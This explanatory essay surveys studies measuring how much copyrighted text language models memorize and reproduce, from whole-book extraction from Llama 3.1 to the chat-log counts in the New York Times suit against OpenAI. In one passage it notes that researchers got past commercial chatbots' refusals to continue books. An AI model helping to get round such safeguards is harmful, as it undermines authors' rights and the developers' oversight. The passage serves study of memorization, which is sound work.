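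The same variation is a problem for authors who want to sue as a group, because members of a class action must have common issues and injuries. Cooper and colleagues found large differences even between books by the same author. Their results can't be used to estimate what share of all books Llama has memorized, because they deliberately picked the 50 books to include bestsellers, academic books and books by authors suing Meta. Most of the 50 showed little memorization in any model. They suspect that models memorize more of popular books because other websites repeat so much of their text.

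### The whole book from its first line

Each test described so far starts from 50 tokens of the real book. Cooper and colleagues also tried to extract all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B by giving it only the first line of chapter one (60 tokens).

Random sampling would almost never reproduce the novel's 100,000 or so tokens without an error, even at the average probability of above 99.6% that the model gave the true tokens in one passage they tested. They instead used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once (eight in this case), extends each, and drops the least probable. It involves no randomness, so the same prompt gives the same result every time.

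The researchers had the model write 50 tokens, added those to the prompt, and repeated. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, they dropped the oldest text to make room for the new, and from then on the model continued only from its own output. They had to add only the next chapter heading, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. They needed nine attempts, with various settings, to get the entire book. A word-by-word comparison with the original gave a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is identical. Most of the differences were in formatting or in spellings such as "Mom" for "Mum", though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

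This is much stronger than the 90.89% in the table because it shows that the memorized passages join up. However, it covers only one book and one model, and the model is unusual because it had no further training as a chatbot.

### A newer book by the same author as a baseline

A 1% chance of producing 50 exact tokens looks far too high for coincidence. Earlier work had checked this by scoring text from outside the training data, which models reproduced much less often, but it hadn't used the comparison to set a threshold for claiming memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) set one by pairing each of four books in Books3 with another by the same author that came out after Llama 3.1's training data ended. The model can't have memorized the newer book, so the most probable passage in it shows how high that kind of prose can score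 through predictability alone.

Some quotations had to be removed from the newer books first. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had certainly seen. With such quotations removed, the highest probabilities in the newer books were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. *Harry Potter* wasn't among the four pairs, but a 1% threshold is at least nineteen orders of magnitude above any probability in these controls.

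With the newer book as the threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. The fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, had only one passage above its threshold.

Most of this text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of one exact copy, and at a thousand attempts a second that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that someone could expect to extract falls from 68.5% to 12.3%, or to 18.7% if up to five token edits are allowed. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that beats the baseline and that someone could obtain with a realistic number of attempts. That seems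 right to me for copyright purposes, because the larger figure bears on complaints about what is in the weights, and the smaller on complaints about what could reach a reader.

### Fifty words in *Kadrey v. Meta*

There was much less evidence of reproduction in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which authors including Kadrey and Coates sued Meta for training Llama on their books. According to the law firm Finnegan, the court noted that Llama would not produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even with "adversarial" prompts designed to make it regurgitate. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) adds that the court rejected the argument that Llama's outputs would regurgitate the books and replace them, though it was more receptive to a different theory of market harm.

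The experimental results for *Sandman Slim* agree with the court's finding. The results for Coates's book are harder to reconcile with a limit of 50 words, since nearly a third of the book passed the memorization test. Part of the explanation is probably that many of those passages are too improbable for anyone to extract. The sliding test also counts passages of 50 tokens, or about 37 words of a novel, which is shorter than the court's 50 words. A model could in principle output many such passages, each from a different prompt, without ever producing 51 words in a row.

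The 50-word figure is the length of the longest copy that somebody obtained with particular prompts. It isn't an estimate of how much of the plaintiffs' books Llama memorized, and it doesn't cover Rowling's books, because she wasn't a plaintiff.

### Measuring long outputs from commercial models

Outsiders can't calculate extraction probabilities for a typical commercial chatbot, because the company returns the text without the probabilities behind it. Chatbots also tend to answer a prompt instead of continuing it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues therefore gave each model a short opening from a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked for the continuation. If the reply was close enough to the real text, they kept asking for more without supplying anything further from the book. For some of their results, they had to overcome the models'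 refusals.

This produces a very long text that may follow the book for pages, drift away and come back. An exact comparison would fail at the first changed comma, and a count of short shared phrases would give credit for ordinary English. Their measure, near-verbatim recall, works in steps:

1. Find the longest run of words that the output and the book share exactly, then repeat the search in the text before and after it.
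2. Join neighbouring runs if no more than 2 words separate them in either text.
3. Discard anything shorter than 20 words.
4. Join again, this time across gaps of up to 10 words.
5. Discard anything shorter than 100 words.

The score is the number of matched words that remain, divided by the number of words in the book.

Suppose an output matches the book for 60 words, changes one word, matches for 15, changes eight, and matches for another 50. Step 2 joins the first two runs into a block of 75 words. The 50-word run is long enough to pass step 3, and step 4 joins it to the block. The result has 125 matched words, not counting the nine changed ones, and passes the final filter. A perfect run of 90 words with nothing similar near it scores zero. The method also ignores most text that comes out in the wrong order, so it probably understates the copying.

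These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These figures don't support a ranking of the models, because each comes from a single run and the settings differ from model to model. Ahmed and colleagues chose Gemini's settings because they worked best on this book. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. They extracted more from it in a more intensive test that used more of the book's own text, so the 4% figure, which is still about 3,200 words, partly measures the refusal.

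*Harry Potter* was also far from typical. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright, and picked most of them because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of each of *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other runs on books in copyright recovered 10% or less. None of the four models got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel.

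As a control, they used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after training had ended for all four models. None of the models could continue its opening either. This is the right outcome, but the test stopped there, so the control never produced a long output to score. The final filter protects better against false alarms, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce 100 words of a novel by chance.

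### Counting covered words after fine-tuning

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), who did not run the deletion experiment, reported even more striking figures with a different measure. They fine-tuned three models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) to turn plot summaries into prose, using particular authors' published books as examples. Then they gave the models summaries of excerpts from books outside the fine-tuning data. If a model wrote out the original text of such a book, it must have learned that text before fine-tuning.

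The researchers tested 81 books by 47 authors and collected 100 outputs for every excerpt. Their main measure was word coverage, the share of a book's words that fall inside a run of at least five consecutive words found in any output. Before calculating it, they removed five-word sequences that also appeared in the prompt. They separately reported the longest run in a single output.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% coverage and never matched more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on only Haruki Murakami's novels, the three models averaged 48.5% coverage on books by other authors, and the highest scores were around 90%. The longest run of matching words exceeded 460.

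Cooper co-wrote the studies of Llama and of commercial chatbots. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) accepts the long runs as genuine extraction but rejects the coverage figures for two main reasons.

One is that five words are too few. The outputs for each book add up to about a hundred times the length of the book, and a five-word match anywhere in them counts. Short matches can overstate extraction even in stricter tests. When Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia with 10-token targets, it correctly completed 7.54% of training passages, but also 1.84% of passages written after its training data ended. About a quarter of the apparent extraction could therefore have occurred without training on the passages. With 50-token targets, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

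The other objection is that the summary in a prompt can supply words that the model is supposed to reproduce from memory. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "Martha carried the lamp down to the cellar", and the summary reads "Martha takes a lamp and goes down into the cellar, carrying it carefully". A competent writer could arrive at the original sentence from that summary. If the model produced that sentence, all eight words would count as memorized, because the sentence and the summary share no run of five words for the filter to remove.

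Liu and colleagues address part of this in the current version of the paper. They scored books against outputs that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books, and found an average coverage of 11.1%. This is a useful estimate of how much coverage occurs by coincidence, and the averages after fine-tuning are well above it. But the models wrote those outputs from summaries of a different book, so the control can't detect leakage from summaries of the right one. Liu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its excerpt and the length of the longest match the model produced. This is somewhat reassuring about the long matches, which Cooper didn't dispute, but less so about the short ones.

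Breaking the coverage down by run length is more informative. Across the Murakami experiments, an average of 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Multiplying 5.6% by the average coverage of 48.5% suggests that long runs make up about 3% of a typical book. Some books are striking exceptions, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where runs of 50 words or more from GPT-4o cover 68.9% of the text, which neither coincidence nor the summaries could explain.

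Coverage can also rise without clearer signs of copying. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories instead of real novels, its coverage of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, while the longest run stayed at 18 words. Nobody has yet run the experiment Cooper asks for, which would repeat the whole procedure, summaries included, on novels published after the models' training ended. Until someone does, the headline coverage figures are not good evidence of memorization, though the long runs are.

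Liu and colleagues also reported two findings that rest partly on longer matches. They compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B with and without chatbot training. The version without it reached up to 92% coverage, with runs of up to 2,680 words. The chatbot version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning brought it back up to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Chatbot training seems to suppress the copies without erasing them.

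They also tried to find out where the models got the books by searching two large collections of web text for the longest extracted runs. Around 90% of the runs over 150 words were missing when the search required an exact match, but only about 13% were missing when it ignored capitals and punctuation. Like the exact-match filters in the deletion experiment, the exact search missed most of the copies because of small differences. All but one of the 81 books appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirate collection, so complete pirated copies are a plausible source. That 13% of the runs were still missing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since the two collections don't contain the whole web.

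These commercial models are now outdated. Ahmed and colleagues ran their tests in August and September 2025, and by the end of November Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface. Nobody seems to have published a test of whole-book extraction from the newer commercial models, so we can't infer from these results what current chatbots would output. Llama 3.1 70B is old as well, but people downloaded it about 105,000 times in May 2025 alone, and nobody else can update or filter the copies they hold.

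### The tester already has the book

In nearly all of these experiments, the person extracting the book starts with a copy of it. AI companies can reasonably ask why anyone would go to such trouble to get a text they already have.

The sliding test is evidence of memorization even though the researchers had a copy of the book. They give the model 50 tokens of the book and score it on the next 50, which are not in the prompt. If the model produces those tokens far more often than it could for a book it had not seen, the text came from its weights.

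The need to supply text from the book is a much better objection to claims that people will use the model in place of the book. Someone who needs a page of the novel to get the next few lines has gained very little. For some books, though, the opening is enough, and the first line of *Harry Potter* is easy to find. Starting from the opening, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about three quarters of the novel at a cost of $2.44, less than the price of most paperbacks.

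The researchers also needed the book to check the result, and this requirement is harder to avoid. They chose their settings by comparing outputs with the original. For Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter* that work is done, so anyone who runs the published code gets the same text without owning the novel. For other books, a reader without the original couldn't tell how far to trust the output. When GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, its near-verbatim recall was zero, yet it wrote fluent scenes with the right characters and setting. A reader who didn't know the novel could easily take them for George R.R. Martin's.

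The objection is strongest against word coverage. The tester needs the book to write the summaries, to pick the matching fragments out of thousands of outputs, and to put them in order. Cooper estimates that generating the outputs cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or about $140 per book. This makes Liu and colleagues' procedure a poor example of their suggestion that users might extract books "with little effort" instead of paying for them. Cooper and colleagues said there are easier ways to pirate a book than their experiments on Llama, which were much cheaper.

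Copying can also happen by accident. A novelist might use a fine-tuned writing assistant to expand an outline and receive a paragraph from someone else's book. Liu and colleagues found that the copied text often came from a different part of the book than the one they had summarised. For GPT-4o, this was true of 39.9% of the copied runs longer than 20 words. The novelist doesn't have the original book, so has no easy way to notice the copying before publishing.

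## Tracing ordinary output back to an open training set

The experiments on *Harry Potter* began with a book and tested whether a model could produce it. They can't show how much copied text appears in ordinary answers, because an answer may match pages in the training data that nobody thought to test. To measure that, researchers have to start with the answers and search the whole training set for matching text.

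Outsiders can't trace a commercial model's output back to its training data, because developers keep that data private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both the weights and the training data of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's tool for searching that data. (Two other teams, each led by a different Liu, ran the deletion and fine-tuning experiments.) The tool highlights phrases in a chatbot's answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about four and a half seconds.

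### Finding matches among trillions of tokens

The speed comes from an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. If the whole training set were "the old ferry crossed the river", the list would be:

- crossed the river
- ferry crossed the river
- old ferry crossed the river
- river
- the old ferry crossed the river
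- the river

To look up "the old bridge", the program finds where the phrase would fall in this list, which is just before "the old ferry crossed the river". The entry that shares the longest opening with the phrase must be next to that spot. Here the longest match is two words, "the old". The program finds the spot by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has left to search, which takes about 40 steps for trillions of tokens.

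OLMoTrace repeats the lookup from every token of the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. Many everyday phrases still remain, so the tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and ranks the matches with the lowest product first. Five tokens that each make up 1% of the training data give a product of 10⁻¹⁰, while three tokens that each make up a millionth of it give 10⁻¹⁸, so the shorter but rarer phrase ranks higher. The tool keeps one match for every twenty tokens of the answer, starting with the rarest. Liu and colleagues had tried keeping the longest matches instead, but those led to less relevant documents.

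Finally, the tool retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace traced "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model may have learned the phrase elsewhere, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an output. Their other examples are a sentence about when the Space Needle was built and a line of arithmetic. Both match the training data exactly, but copyright doesn't protect facts or arithmetic.

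### N-gram novelty

N-gram novelty measures how much a model copies by calculating the share of n-token sequences in a text that occur nowhere in the training data. OLMoTrace doesn't measure this, because the number of matches it keeps depends on the length of the answer.

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) illustrates n-gram novelty with letters in place of tokens. Suppose the training data contains only "hello" and "world", and a model writes "lloyd". One of its five letters is new, as are two of its four pairs, two of its three triples and both of its four-letter sequences. Novelty therefore rises from 20% for single letters to 100% for four-letter sequences.

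Merrill and colleagues had Pythia 12B write 500 texts without a prompt, then searched its training set for every sequence of tokens in them. For comparison, they used human writing from Reddit posts and scientific papers that postdated the training collection's cut-off. Documents held out from the same collection were unsuitable because a quarter of them shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data.

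| Sequence length | New in Pythia's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Pythia produces more new two-token sequences than people do, but fewer new ten-token sequences. By contrast, the first such study, by Thomas McCoy and colleagues in 2021, found that smaller models trained on much less text produced fewer new short sequences than people and more new long ones.

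Sampling settings affected how much of the text was new more than whether Pythia or a person wrote it. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, which makes the model favour the likeliest tokens more strongly, cut the share of new ten-token sequences from 93% to 71%. Much of the matching text was boilerplate. One 64-token run came from an Apache software licence notice that occurs about 45,000 times in the training data.

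### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, count words instead of sequences. They choose a minimum length L and calculate the share of words in a text that fall outside every matching run of L or more words. Suppose a 20-word sentence contains one matching run of seven words and another of five. When L is 5, eight of the 20 words fall outside the runs, or 40%. When L is 6 or 7, only the seven-word run counts, so the share is 65%. When L is 8 or more, neither run counts and the share is 100%. The Creativity Index is the sum of these shares over a range of minimum lengths.

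Combining the shares for several match lengths avoids having to choose one, but it hides what kind of matching occurred. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), which compares responses with a set of reference responses, averages the shares for lengths from 5 to 12. On that scale, a 200-word text containing 32 separate five-word stock phrases scores 90%, the same as one of equal length containing a single copied 20-word sentence, which a copyright owner would care about much more.

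Lu and colleagues compared human writing with text from models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, using 900 million web documents as the reference. Human writing scored 52% higher for novels, 31% higher for poems and 115% higher for speeches. The human texts were published books, popular poems and famous speeches, so the results don't describe the average person. Scores also varied widely among published writers. *The Hunger Games* scored 35% higher than *Twilight*, a larger gap than the one between human and machine poems.

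When Lu and colleagues also counted close paraphrases, humans' lead over the models for novels grew from 52% to 103%, which suggests that exact matching had missed a lot of borrowed material in the models' text. Further training as a chatbot lowered the models' scores by 30% on exact matches but only 9% with paraphrases included, so it apparently pushed them toward stock wording more than stock content.

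The method doesn't work for a model whose training data isn't in the index. The web collection ended two years before GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, so GPT-4 would have looked more original than it was. Lu and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4's output with text generated by three other models, and human novels scored 30% higher than GPT-4 for originality. This shows that GPT-4's writing resembles other models' writing more than novelists' writing does, but not that GPT-4 copied anything.

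Even a sound measure of new wording is a poor guide to literary merit. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in stories by people and by OLMo models. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense and fit its context. About 91% of the expressions in the most novel quarter did not count as creative. This was partly because the writers rarely called anything original, but in the OLMo stories, newer wording was also less likely to fit the context. In a small follow-up, GPT-5 wrote of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which scored high for novelty but did not fit its passage. "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a human story, scored low for novelty but counted as creative.

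### What ordinary requests produce

Text generated without a prompt is a poor guide to what users receive. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, 2024) gave chatbots 3,696 ordinary requests for text such as stories, film reviews and tutorials. They measured how much of each answer fell within a string of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the web, excluding text already in the request.

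Aerni and colleagues set a match threshold of 50 characters because they expected less copying in response to ordinary requests. Extraction studies usually require 50 tokens, which is three to four times as much text. Aerni and colleagues acknowledge that their lower threshold catches common idioms as well as distinctive passages. For example, Llama 3.1 8B wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which is 50 characters long and which many people could write independently.

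The average overlap ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. It was at least three times as high for explanatory writing as for creative writing, and reached 27% for encyclopedia articles. Two public collections of real conversations with older models gave similar rates. (Searches of much larger chat logs in litigation have a section of their own.)

For comparison, Aerni and colleagues measured the overlap with the web in stories, explanations and film reviews that people posted after the models' training data ended. The median was zero for all three kinds of text. The average for film reviews was above 7%, though, because some reviewers had plagiarized older reviews. Of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 122 were copies. The median is therefore a better guide to how much an honest writer overlaps with the web by chance.

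The measured amount of copying depends heavily on the minimum length counted as a match. Nearly every model output contained a 30-character match, about 2.5% contained one of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. These rare long matches are the clearest evidence of memorization. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of existing code in a tutorial on setting up a web server. Telling the models to avoid any text found online cut Llama 3.1's average copying from around 16% to around 6%, but some outputs still contained copied strings of 600 to 700 characters.

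Some of the long matches were quotations, which may be lawful. The models attributed some correctly and others wrongly or not at all, but an overlap score counts them all the same way.

The search covered 10 terabytes of web text from before April 2022, a stand-in for the models' secret training data. It missed newer pages and private sources, so the true overlap is probably higher. Overlap was almost twice as high for news stories about events before the models' knowledge cutoffs as for stories about later events. Aerni and colleagues attribute this difference to memorization, but the searched text contained no reports of the later events, so even a human journalist writing about them would have matched it less often.

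### Newer models and longer matches

Those chatbots are now several generations old. The best recent measurements are in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), for which Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech tested three open models against their actual training data. The largest was the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, which outperformed other fully open models of its size, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). Barmina and colleagues found that the code for OLMoTrace wasn't public, so they rebuilt it from the published description. The index for OLMo 3 takes up 52 terabytes, which explains the interest in compressed alternatives such as *Infini-gram mini* (2025).

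The table gives the share of OLMo 3's outputs, each up to 256 tokens long, that contained a matching run of at least 20 or 50 tokens.

| Prompt | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| A sentence resembling the training data | 20.4% | 1.7% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 46.0% | 9.0% |
| One common word | 39.4% | 8.6% |
| Nothing | 84.3% | 41.4% |

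Raising the minimum match length from 20 to 50 tokens cuts the rate for everyday sentences by a factor of eleven, but only halves the rate for outputs generated without a prompt. Most of the long matches in those unprompted outputs were programming exercises and other code. When Barmina and colleagues removed outputs that looked like code, the 41.4% rate fell to 8.7%.

The usual extraction test, which checks only for the correct continuation of the prompt, would have missed most of the long matches in the third row because they came from other documents. Across the three models, only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs contained the true next 50 tokens of the document in the prompt.

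The everyday sentences are the prompts closest to normal use, but they aren't requests. OLMo 3 was also tested without chatbot training, which could raise or lower the rates.

Researchers have not yet settled how long a match must be to rule out chance. Barmina and colleagues searched the training data for their own prompts and found none in full. For OLMo 3, the prompts contained matching runs of about seven tokens on average, and 0.8% of the prompts resembling the training data had a run of at least 20. But the prompts averaged only about 12 tokens, so human texts as long as the outputs would presumably contain more chance matches.

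A longer minimum can make a test more sensitive as well as stricter. In the OLMo 2 tests mentioned earlier, Cooper and colleagues also set the threshold for each length so that the same small share of unseen passages passed. The 50-token test then detected more memorization than the 10-token test, because long passages make it easier to tell memory from good guessing.

The choice of denominator can matter even more than the match length. *Mimir* (2026) reports that extraction prompts produced matches of 50 tokens or more with at most 0.015% of the documents in any of four training collections. However, the audit used only 500 such prompts per collection, and the collection with the highest rate held 1.8 million documents. The percentage is low mostly because there were so few prompts, and it doesn't measure how often an output contains copied text.

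There is much less evidence for the newest commercial models. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had several GPT models, including a version of GPT-6, write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The overlap between the generated and real papers, measured in runs of 8 and 13 words, gave no sign that the models had reproduced papers from 2019 that were probably in their training data. But the study compared each generated paper only with the real one it was based on and one unrelated paper as a baseline, so it would have missed copying from anywhere else.

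### Copies that an exact search misses

Small changes can defeat these tools. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets, which rarely contained a changed name. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names left only short matches that many files shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

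Having the complete training set doesn't solve this problem. When *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the deletion experiment with OLMo 2 1B, the model could still complete a substantial share of the deleted sequences, and an exact search would label those completions as new text. A reworded plot can infringe copyright without sharing any long phrase with the original, so it is even harder to detect with an exact search.

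## Counting copied news articles in 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The studies of ordinary output relied on researchers' own prompts and small public collections of chats. Measuring how often real users receive copied text requires searching their conversations, which chatbot companies normally keep private. Lawsuits against OpenAI have opened some of them to examination. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the Daily News group of newspapers, the technology publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and *The Intercept* later brought their own cases. A federal court in New York is handling these cases together with similar ones from book authors, under the name *In re OpenAI*. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*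 reports that Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

On September 4, 2026, both sides asked Stein to decide central issues without a trial. OpenAI reports in its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that its expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of "verbatim regurgitation", a rate of 0.00012%.

### What each side counted

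OpenAI also lists the rates that the publishers' experts found. The last two columns of the table show how many copies each rate implies for the 20 million conversations and for the 108 million that the company eventually produced.

| Expert for | Rate per conversation | Copies if 20 million searched | Copies if 108 million searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 | – |
| The *Times* and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 22 | 119 |
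| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 | 22 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 | 9 |
| *The Intercept* | 0.000002% | 0.4 | 2 |

The rate for *The Intercept* works out to 0.4 of a copy in 20 million conversations, so its expert must have searched more than 20 million. The *Times* figure probably comes from the 20 million, because OpenAI counts only 68 alleged copies of news articles in both sides' opening expert reports combined. If each publisher's expert looked only for that publisher's articles, it makes sense to add the four rates. They total 0.00014%, so the two sides barely disagree about how many copies these searches found.

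OpenAI doesn't state how long a passage had to be to count. It says the longest copies were 29 and 43 words, or one to three sentences of an article. The numbering of the evidence it cites suggests these figures come from other publishers' analyses, so they may not cover the *Times*.

Aerni and colleagues found far more overlap in ordinary answers, but they counted short matches with any text on the web, whereas these experts looked for particular publishers' articles.

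The publishers' main brief is largely about a different count, the number of articles that OpenAI and Microsoft copied to build their products. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the publishers assert rights in more than 10.8 million articles. OpenAI replies that the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million in its training data.

Web pages often contain altered or partial copies of an article, so the publishers set thresholds for a match. The *Times* and the Daily News group ask for judgment only on articles that pass two tests. At least 80% of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the defendants' copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words. Before comparing the texts, the experts removed quoted material and all characters except letters.

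Ziff Davis measures containment, the share of one text's words that also occur in the other. It treats 95% containment as an exact match. For a revised version, it requires 80% containment and a Jaccard similarity above 50%. The Jaccard condition helps exclude very long pages that happen to contain most of the words in a short article. Their Jaccard similarity is low because the measure also counts their many other words.

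These thresholds identify articles in a training collection. A model could train on all 6.3 million articles and never show a user a sentence from any of them, so the publishers' count and OpenAI's count of 24 can both be right.

### Dividing the same 24 by something else

The rate of 0.00012% is a share of all conversations, including those unrelated to news, such as requests for a cake recipe or help with a spreadsheet. Other denominators give very different rates.

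| Denominator | Number | Rate for 24 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers | 95 million | 0.000025% |
| Conversations | 20 million | 0.00012% |
| Articles in the lawsuit | 10.8 million | 0.00022% at most |
| Conversations relevant to the claims | fewer than 2,000 | more than 1.2% |

The last row uses a figure from an earlier dispute, in which OpenAI (2025) objected to handing over the conversations and argued that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the publishers' claims about copied answers. That leaves fewer than 2,000, and 24 copies among 2,000 conversations is a rate of 1.2%, ten thousand times the headline figure. The 1.2% is only an illustration, because lawyers produced the 99.99% figure to argue for privacy, and a conversation may have counted as relevant partly because its answer contained a publisher's text. But it shows how much the conversations unrelated to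 news lower the headline rate.

The number of answers comes from OpenAI (2026), the brief the company filed the same day in the authors' cases. OpenAI's expert searched the 95 million answers in the 20 million conversations for text from 212 books and found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim copies. OpenAI gives the rate as 0.00007%, which is 14 divided by the number of conversations. Dividing by the number of answers would give a rate almost five times lower.

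The same brief also gives the copies as a share of each book. Twelve of the 14 were 32 words or shorter, the other two were 67 and 122 words, and OpenAI says none exceeded 0.017% of a book. A 122-word passage would be that small a share only if the book had more than 700,000 words, several times the length of most novels, so one of those figures may be a mistake. Measuring copies as a percentage also makes them look smaller in longer works. A 43-word copy is about 0.04% of a 100,000-word novel and 9% of a 500-word news report.

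The share of conversations in which ChatGPT copies an article depends on how often people ask for articles and how often ChatGPT supplies the text when asked. Demand for the articles in this lawsuit is probably low. OpenAI points out that more than 95% of the *Times* articles appeared before November 2015 and two thirds before 1981, and that the publishers' claims include a list of sports results from 1941. A publisher worried about readers using ChatGPT to get around a paywall would want to know how often requests for an article succeed. To estimate that, the experts would have to identify every conversation in which someone asked for an article, including those in which ChatGPT didn't supply it.

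The examples in the *Times*'s complaint don't show how many attempts produced no copied text. In March 2026, OpenAI asked Wang to order the publishers to hand over the prompts and outputs behind those examples, and to let it question the consultant who had worked on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). A complete record of the attempts would at least let readers calculate what share of them produced copied text.

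### How much a count of zero rules out

OpenAI's expert also chose 710 of the publishers' articles at random, submitted his own prompts about them, and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs.

A count of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. As with repeated attempts at extraction, the chance of seeing no copy in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

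*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

For 68,000 outputs, 3/n is about 0.0044%, or one output in 22,700. The test rules out rates above 0.0044% with 95% confidence, but the rate could still be 37 times the 0.00012% that the same expert found in real conversations.

The outputs weren't really independent either. Each article had about 96, and the earlier experiments on books showed that a model can memorize one text almost completely and another hardly at all. If ChatGPT had memorized only a few of the publishers' articles, the result would depend mainly on whether any of them were among the 710. Applying the same formula to articles instead of outputs gives an upper limit of 3/710, or 0.42%, so these prompts could still work for about 45,000 of the 10.8 million articles.

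OpenAI says only that the prompts were "about" the articles. Someone who asks about a hurricane isn't asking the model to recite a report on it, so the test is more informative about people who want information than about those who want an article's text.

### Tests designed to force copies

Experts on both sides also tried to make the models reproduce articles. All the results below come from OpenAI's account.

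| | OpenAI's expert | Experts for the *Times*, Daily News group and Ziff Davis |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | over 9,400 | over 250 million |
| Articles | 19, one from each outlet | these publishers' articles in the lawsuit |
| Articles partly reproduced | not stated | under 2.6% |
| Average share reproduced | 2.3% of each of the 19 | under 4.4% of each article partly reproduced |

The publishers' experts used settings available only to software developers and some models that OpenAI had not released to the public. OpenAI argues that no ordinary user would go to such lengths. That is a good reason not to use the results to estimate what users receive, but the tests are better evidence of memorization than the chat logs are, for the same reason the *Harry Potter* experiments were.

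The low percentages still represent many articles. If the experts tested everything, the upper limit is about 280,000 articles, or 2.6% of 10.8 million. The actual number would be lower because the true share is below 2.6% and two of the five publishers didn't take part in these tests. If the experts tested only some of the articles, the share among those was higher.

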